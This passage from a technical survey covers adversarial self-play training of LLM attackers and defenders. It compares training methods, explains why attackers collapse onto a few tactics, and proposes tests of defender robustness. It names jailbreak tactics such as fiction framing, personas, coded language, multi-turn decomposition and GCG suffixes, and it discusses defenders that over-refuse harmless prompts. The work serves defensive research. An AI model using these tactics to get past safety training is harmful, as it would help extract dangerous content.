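Because there is so little theory, researchers judge convergence mostly from training curves. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable. Both players' rewards fluctuated widely and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined, whereas DPO and IPO produced similar, steady curves. Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, with AdvGRPO and called every run stable.

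The two teams mean different things by the word. Paulus and colleagues looked at how much the attacker's and defender's rewards moved. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked mainly at whether the defender stayed helpful on held-out harmless prompts. It did in every version and with every random seed, but their attacker and defender rewards also fluctuated for most of the run.

A defender can stay helpful while its safety varies a great deal. Even the AdvGRPO runs without separate normalisation or a pretrained attacker were stable in helpfulness, although their attack success rates on WildJailbreak differed widely between seeds.

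AdvGame's comparison also changed more than the training method. Its GRPO run used a pointwise judge and generated text with the current model, while the DPO and IPO runs used a pairwise judge and generated text with averaged models. Paulus and colleagues accept that a better hyperparameter search or better rewards might improve GRPO.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' ablations, helpfulness stayed high when they removed separate normalisation, the pretrained attacker or the ten-step turns, so none of these alone can explain why training didn't collapse. Other differences still might, since AdvGRPO trains small adapters, uses GPT-4.1 as its judge and rejects answers that switch language to evade scoring. The evidence suggests that GRPO can train both sides without ruining the defender's usefulness, but that its effect on safety is less repeatable.

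### Dips and plateaus

Wallace and colleagues report a third pattern in their controlled experiments for GPT-Red. The attacker's success against a particular defender repeatedly rose and then dipped. They interpret each dip as the defender learning to resist the current strategy, after which the attacker finds another. The attacker made simple attempts to override the system message early on, and only later used more complex ones, such as imitating the defender's own reasoning.

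Such a curve is ambiguous on its own, because the patching game also produces repeated dips without overall progress. Two other measurements suggest that the training did make progress. The defender's resistance to held-out direct injections rose fairly steadily. And when the researchers ran saved attackers against saved defenders, later attackers were nearly always better against every defender. In a pure cycle, an attacker that had returned to an old strategy would do no better than the first one to use it.

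This is good evidence against pure cycling, but the attackers' improvement shows that the game had not settled. The test of saved attackers covered only one kind of task, in which a message tries to override higher-priority instructions, so agents that read hostile web pages might behave differently.

It is also easy to misread a flat curve as a sign that training has settled. Suppose a defender handles four groups of topics, each at a different point in the patching cycle. The groups' attack success rates are 60%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and at every turn each group moves to the next rate in that list, returning to 60% after 10%. The average stays at the equilibrium value of 35%, even though the defender is exploitable in all four groups.

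Learning can also stop for reasons unrelated to equilibrium. A GRPO attacker with pass-or-fail rewards, groups of eight attempts and a 1% success rate would get no signal from 92% of its groups. AdvGRPO's graded rewards reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

A falling learning rate can also make training look settled. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that rewards converged after about 500 steps, which was also the maximum length of the run. They used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate. If the schedule covered the whole run, the final updates were tiny, and the reward curves would have flattened even if the players could still have improved. Self-RedTeam's learning rate had also fallen by about two-thirds by the time training stopped.

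Bullwinkel and colleagues take their final defender from the point in training where the attacker's reward begins to plateau. They write that neither side improves after that point and that further training risks overfitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. If so, the defender can keep getting worse while the attacker's reward stays flat.

Self-RedTeam's curves show that a plateau can mislead. Liu and colleagues cite the defender's harmlessness rate, which levels off near 100%, as a sign that training reached the safe region their theorem predicts. But the defender trained alone reached near-perfect harmlessness even faster, and they attribute that result to overfitting. A high attacker success rate can also mislead. When the attacker trained alone, its success rate stayed high, but the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%.

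### Measuring the gain that remains

A more informative check is to freeze the defender, train the attacker further and measure how much it gains. At an equilibrium it would gain nothing. The true exploitability of a language model can't be measured, because nobody knows the equilibrium value or the best possible attack, but the attacker's gain is a lower bound on how much the best attack would gain.

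Diao and colleagues' results for SEAS contain this measurement, although they don't present it that way. In each round, the attacker trained on the frozen defender's replies, and they later tested it against that same defender:

| Frozen defender | ASR, attacker before training on it | ASR, attacker after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 0 | 54.9% | 88.2% | 33 points |
| Defender 1 | 59.0% | 90.6% | 32 points |
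| Defender 2 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 41 points |

The gain didn't shrink over the three rounds, so by this measure SEAS got no closer to an equilibrium, even though the attack success rate on fixed test prompts fell steeply.

Other runs look more settled. In Lifelong Safety Alignment, the attacker gained 18 points against the first defender and 5 against the second. Ma and colleagues also measured a steep fall in NashConv, though for a population of small defenders rather than a single one.

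A small gain for the attacker is weaker evidence than a large one, because the attacker may have missed an attack that exists. In Lifelong Safety Alignment, the second defender's own attacker rarely succeeded against it, but an outside attack succeeded far more often.

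## Finding out whether the defender has only learned its own attacker

A defender trains only on the prompts its attacker writes. If the attacker settles on two or three tactics, the defender learns to recognise them, those attacks stop working, and the training curves look excellent. Tactics the attacker never tried may still work as well as before.

A defender's training scores can look excellent even while the attacker is winning. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) pitted a GRPO attacker against a DPO defender. From round 8 to round 12, the defender's pair accuracy was 1.00, meaning it favoured the preferred answer in every pair. Its average loss fell from 0.616 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two. A pair with a loss of 0.04 has about 8% of its initial effect on the model, so the defender had nearly stopped learning.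 Yet late in the run, 57% to 65% of the attacker's prompts still succeeded.

Pair accuracy misleads here because it covers only the two answers in each pair, and the model can still write some other harmful answer.

The attacks in that run were also nearly all alike, with 83% to 88% sharing an opening. When the defender stayed frozen, the share was 80% to 92%, so letting the defender learn did little to keep the attacks varied. These results come from a single random seed, and each defender update took only about 12 optimiser steps. A defender that trained for longer might have forced the attacker to change.

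### Why attackers collapse

Collapse follows from the attacker's objective. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best attacker multiplies each prompt's reference probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the prompt's average reward. Suppose the reference model uses two tactics equally often, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Tactic A succeeds 60% of the time and tactic B 50%:

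| β | Share of attacks that use A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% |

At a low $\beta$, the attacker uses attack A almost exclusively, even though attack B works half the time. If the defender then learns to resist A, B becomes the better choice, which is the main argument for training both sides. But the attacker can switch only if it still tries B occasionally.

Liu and colleagues measured the difference this makes. They took about 250 attacks from late in training from each of two attackers, one trained alone against a fixed defender and one trained through self-play. GPT-4o then assigned each attack to one of 35 known tactics:

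| Main tactic | Attacker trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the request in a detailed context | 86.3% | 27.6% |
| Downplaying the request | not reported | 29.8% |
| Implying the harm | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Giving the request a moral purpose | not reported | 10.7% |
| Coded language | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The last row is $2^H$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ is the entropy of the tactic shares $p_i$. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would score 4.

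Self-play clearly helped, but five of the 35 tactics still accounted for 99% of its attacks. Those attacks were only about 4% more varied in meaning than the untrained model's. The 17.8% gap between self-play and training the attacker alone therefore seems to arise mostly because training the attacker alone made its attacks less varied.

GRPO attackers can collapse in joint training too, as Bullwinkel and colleagues report for AdvGRPO. They tried two remedies while training only the attacker, against GPT-4.1. One adds a bonus for uncertainty over the first five tokens of the attack, which usually set the tactic. The other rescales each token's contribution to the update to keep overall uncertainty steady.

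| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR against GPT-4.1 | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The balancing method changed almost nothing, and the attacker kept presenting requests as material for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also posed as a documentary maker or a security trainer, but it still put each request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Raising the bonus's maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent.

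Both remedies act on tokens, and that is probably why they failed. If each prompt uses one tactic, its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{prompt}) = H(\text{tactic}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{tactic})$$

An attacker can meet an entropy target by rephrasing the same idea, because one tactic with 16 equally likely wordings has the same entropy (4 bits) as four tactics with four wordings each. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new tactics directly, which DACE does with its bonus for rarely used combinations of harm and style. They also suggest giving the attacker several different instructions, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training data, but they tested neither.

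Another remedy is a more varied set of defenders, as in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues saw a collapse against a single defender but give no figures for it. They also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

This works only if the defenders have different weaknesses. Suppose tactic A succeeds 80% of the time on one defender and 20% on another, and tactic B does the reverse. An attacker that always uses A averages 50%, while one that tests the defender first and picks the right tactic gets 80%. If A were the best tactic against both, adding the second defender would not make the attacks more varied.

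### How far resistance transfers

AdvGame's defenders resist attacks that resemble their own attacker's much better than attacks that don't. Paulus and colleagues ran three established attack methods, PAIR, TAP and GCG, directly against each defender. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to refine readable prompts, but TAP explores several branches at once. GCG adds suffixes that are usually gibberish. The last column shows results for the attacker from AdvGame's DPO run, which gets ten tries per request.

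| Model | Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| | AdvGame, DPO | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| | AdvGame, IPO | 8.4% | 9.1% | 30.0% | 8.8% |
| | AdvGame, GRPO | 15.0% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
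| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| | AdvGame, DPO | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| | AdvGame, IPO | 10.3% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 9.8% |
| | AdvGame, GRPO | 7.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The last column shows that the IPO defenders, which trained in separate runs without this attacker, resist it about as well as the DPO defenders that trained against it. So the DPO defenders' low rates don't come only from memorising one opponent's quirks. However, the attackers in both runs started from the same model and seeds, and may have learned similar tactics.

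The defenders' robustness transfers poorly to GCG. Under this attack, AdvGame loses its lead over Self-RedTeam on Qwen. Only the GRPO version of Llama has a low attack success rate, and it also refuses more than half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues targeted only readable attacks, and they point out that a filter can catch gibberish by how improbable the text is. Leaving gibberish to a filter is reasonable, but the filter then becomes part of the defence, so the test should include suffixes optimised to get past it.

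Readable attacks can also get past the defender. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten tries, breaks the Llama DPO defender on 9.7% of requests, while DAN's role-play prompts succeed on 42.0%. People wrote the DAN prompts without any access to the defender, so a gap this large is a strong sign that the defender has overfitted to its own attacker, even though the two tests use different requests.

DAN also exposes a limit of Self-RedTeam. The table compares Liu and colleagues' defenders trained on fixed prompts with those trained through self-play, both with the supervised data:

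| Model | WildJailbreak ASR, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak ASR, self-play | DAN ASR, fixed prompts | DAN ASR, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play helped on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied its seed prompts, and made no difference on DAN. The supervised data may be part of the reason. Without that data, self-play did better than fixed prompts on DAN for all three Qwen models (5.8% vs. 12.4% on the 7-billion-parameter one), though not for the standard Llama.

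Paulus and colleagues retested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had released, which gives a check by another team:

| Test | ASR, Liu and colleagues | Reduction | ASR, Paulus and colleagues | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 43% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 41% |
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 42% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 47% |
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 39% | 45.0% → 37.2% | 17% |
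| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 43% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 0% |

The teams agree closely on the first two tests, but Paulus and colleagues found less than half the benefit on PAIR and none on DAN. They have a rival method to promote. They also used GPT-4o as the judge for the ready-made prompts, so the DAN result may reflect a disagreement between judges about role-play answers. Either way, the original DAN figure isn't safe to rely on.

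Attacks spread over a conversation are harder still to defend against. X-Teaming splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. With three turns and ten plans per request, Self-RedTeam training reduced the attack's success rate only from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The rate fell from 88% to 62% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 66% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Self-RedTeam trains only on single messages, so weak transfer to conversations is unsurprising.

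AdvGRPO's defenders have no comparable figures, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them on ready-made prompts. Training with the larger attacker cut the attack success rate on those prompts by 93% for WildGuardTest but by only 39% for DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the transfer was uneven because the attacker used a narrow range of tactics.

None of this is peculiar to co-trained models: Nasr and colleagues found that many published defences fail against attacks adapted to them.

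### A test procedure

The first test should use attack families that the developer set aside before training and kept out of every later decision, including the choice of settings and checkpoint. Paulus and colleagues, for example, used 256 of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts for validation, which makes WildJailbreak a less independent test of AdvGame than DAN. OpenAI's held-out sets for GPT-5.6, which included its strongest attacks and a whole domain, are a good example to follow.

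A defender fails this test if its attack success rate falls steeply against the training attacker but only slightly against an unseen family of attacks. Small samples can hide a failure, because the true rate could still be almost 3% when none of 100 prompts succeeds.

The next test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. The new attacker should start from different weights, because the old one would tend to repeat its old attacks. The defender fails if the new attacker's success rate rises well above the old one's, and the increase gives a lower bound on exploitability.

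A flat curve is reassuring only if the attacker is strong. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Someone who had run only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the remaining scenarios were safe. It helps to run the same attacker on the untrained defender, because if it fails there too, its failure against the trained defender isn't evidence that training worked.

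Training a model to attack works much better than prompting an ordinary one. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests from 29.0% to 69.5%.

The developer should then test the defender in conversations of several turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 61.0% of HarmBench requests with one message against a Llama 3.1 model that it had not trained on. The version trained for conversations succeeded on 88.5% within five turns. A defender fails if it refuses a request made all at once but supplies the same material in pieces. The developer should report the number of turns and attempts, because the attacker's success rate rises with both.

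The next test is to have a different judge score the stored answers from all these tests. A fresh run would change the attacks as well as the judge. The defender fails if the ASR is much higher under the new judge, especially if the newly flagged answers share a style, which would suggest that the defender learned to write harmful answers that the training judge does not flag. When few attacks succeed, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real successes, so a person should read the answers on which the judges disagree.

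The defender should next be tested on more than one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Paulus and colleagues distinguish XSTest, where individual words look alarming, from WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, where the whole structure resembles a jailbreak. AdvGame's Llama defender improved slightly on XSTest but got much worse on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

Another useful test is to give the defender harmless prompts in the style the training attacker used most. If most attacks were framed as requests for help with a thriller, the developer should make a harmless request for help with one. If the defender refuses, it has learned to recognise the framing instead of the harm.

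General ability needs to be measured on several benchmarks, because a single one can miss serious damage. When Paulus and colleagues tested LAT's released Llama 3 model, it scored 67.2% on MMLU, close to AdvGame's 69.1%. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 15.4%, compared with 71.8% for AdvGame. Some of that drop could come from answer formatting, but users would notice formatting problems too. A defender fails this check if its score collapses on any one kind of task, even if its average stays high.

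The last check is to repeat the whole training run with several random seeds. Two of Liu and colleagues' checkpoints for the abliterated Llama had ASRs of 26.2% and 33.2% on WildJailbreak. The attacker had begun refusing to write attacks by step 200 in the safer one, but not in the other. The safer one also answered fewer harmless prompts (80.8% vs. 84.4%).

Repeating the training shows whether an improvement came from the method or from luck. The method fails this test if results vary widely between runs, or if one run does badly even though the average is good. The developer deploys the model from a single run, so that model has to pass all the other tests itself.

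### A scorecard with invented numbers

Suppose that training has left a defender with these weaknesses:

| Tactic | Share of the training attacker's prompts | ASR when used |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 90% | 1% |
| Professional scenario | 8% | 5% |
| Coded language | 2% | 35% |
| Role-play persona | 0% | 40% |

The training attacker's success rate is $0.90 \times 1\% + 0.08 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 35\% = 2\%$. An attacker that used all four tactics equally often would succeed 20% of the time, and one that used only personas would succeed 40% of the time. With five independent tries, the persona attacker would succeed at least once 92% of the time.

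The training attacker might eventually find the defender's weakness to coded language. About 5% of its groups of eight attempts would contain a successful coded attack, which GRPO would reinforce. But the attacker never tries a persona, so it can't be rewarded for one, and training it for longer could leave that weakness in place.

The full set of tests on this defender might look like this:

| Test | Before training | After training | Result |
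|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, training attacker | 60% | 2% | looks excellent |
| ASR, unseen family (personas) | 50% | 40% | fails |
| ASR, fresh attacker | 65% | 38% | fails |
| ASR, five-turn conversations | 80% | 70% | fails |
| ASR, training attacker's prompts, another judge | 62% | 5% | some harm missed, worth reading |
| Harmless fiction requests answered | 98% | 61% | fails |
| General knowledge | 72% | 72% | passes |
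| General reasoning | 68% | 67% | passes |
| ASR, personas, three seeds | 48%, 50%, 51% | 22%, 40%, 47% | fails, and varies widely |

The defender now answers fewer harmless fiction requests, which explains much of the 2%. It has partly learned to refuse fiction, and that was enough to beat an attacker that mostly wrote fiction requests.

Adding persona prompts to the training data is the obvious repair, and it may well fix the weakness. But personas would then no longer be an unseen family, so a low ASR on them would be little evidence of how the defender will handle the next tactic. The developer needs to hold out another family before making the repair.
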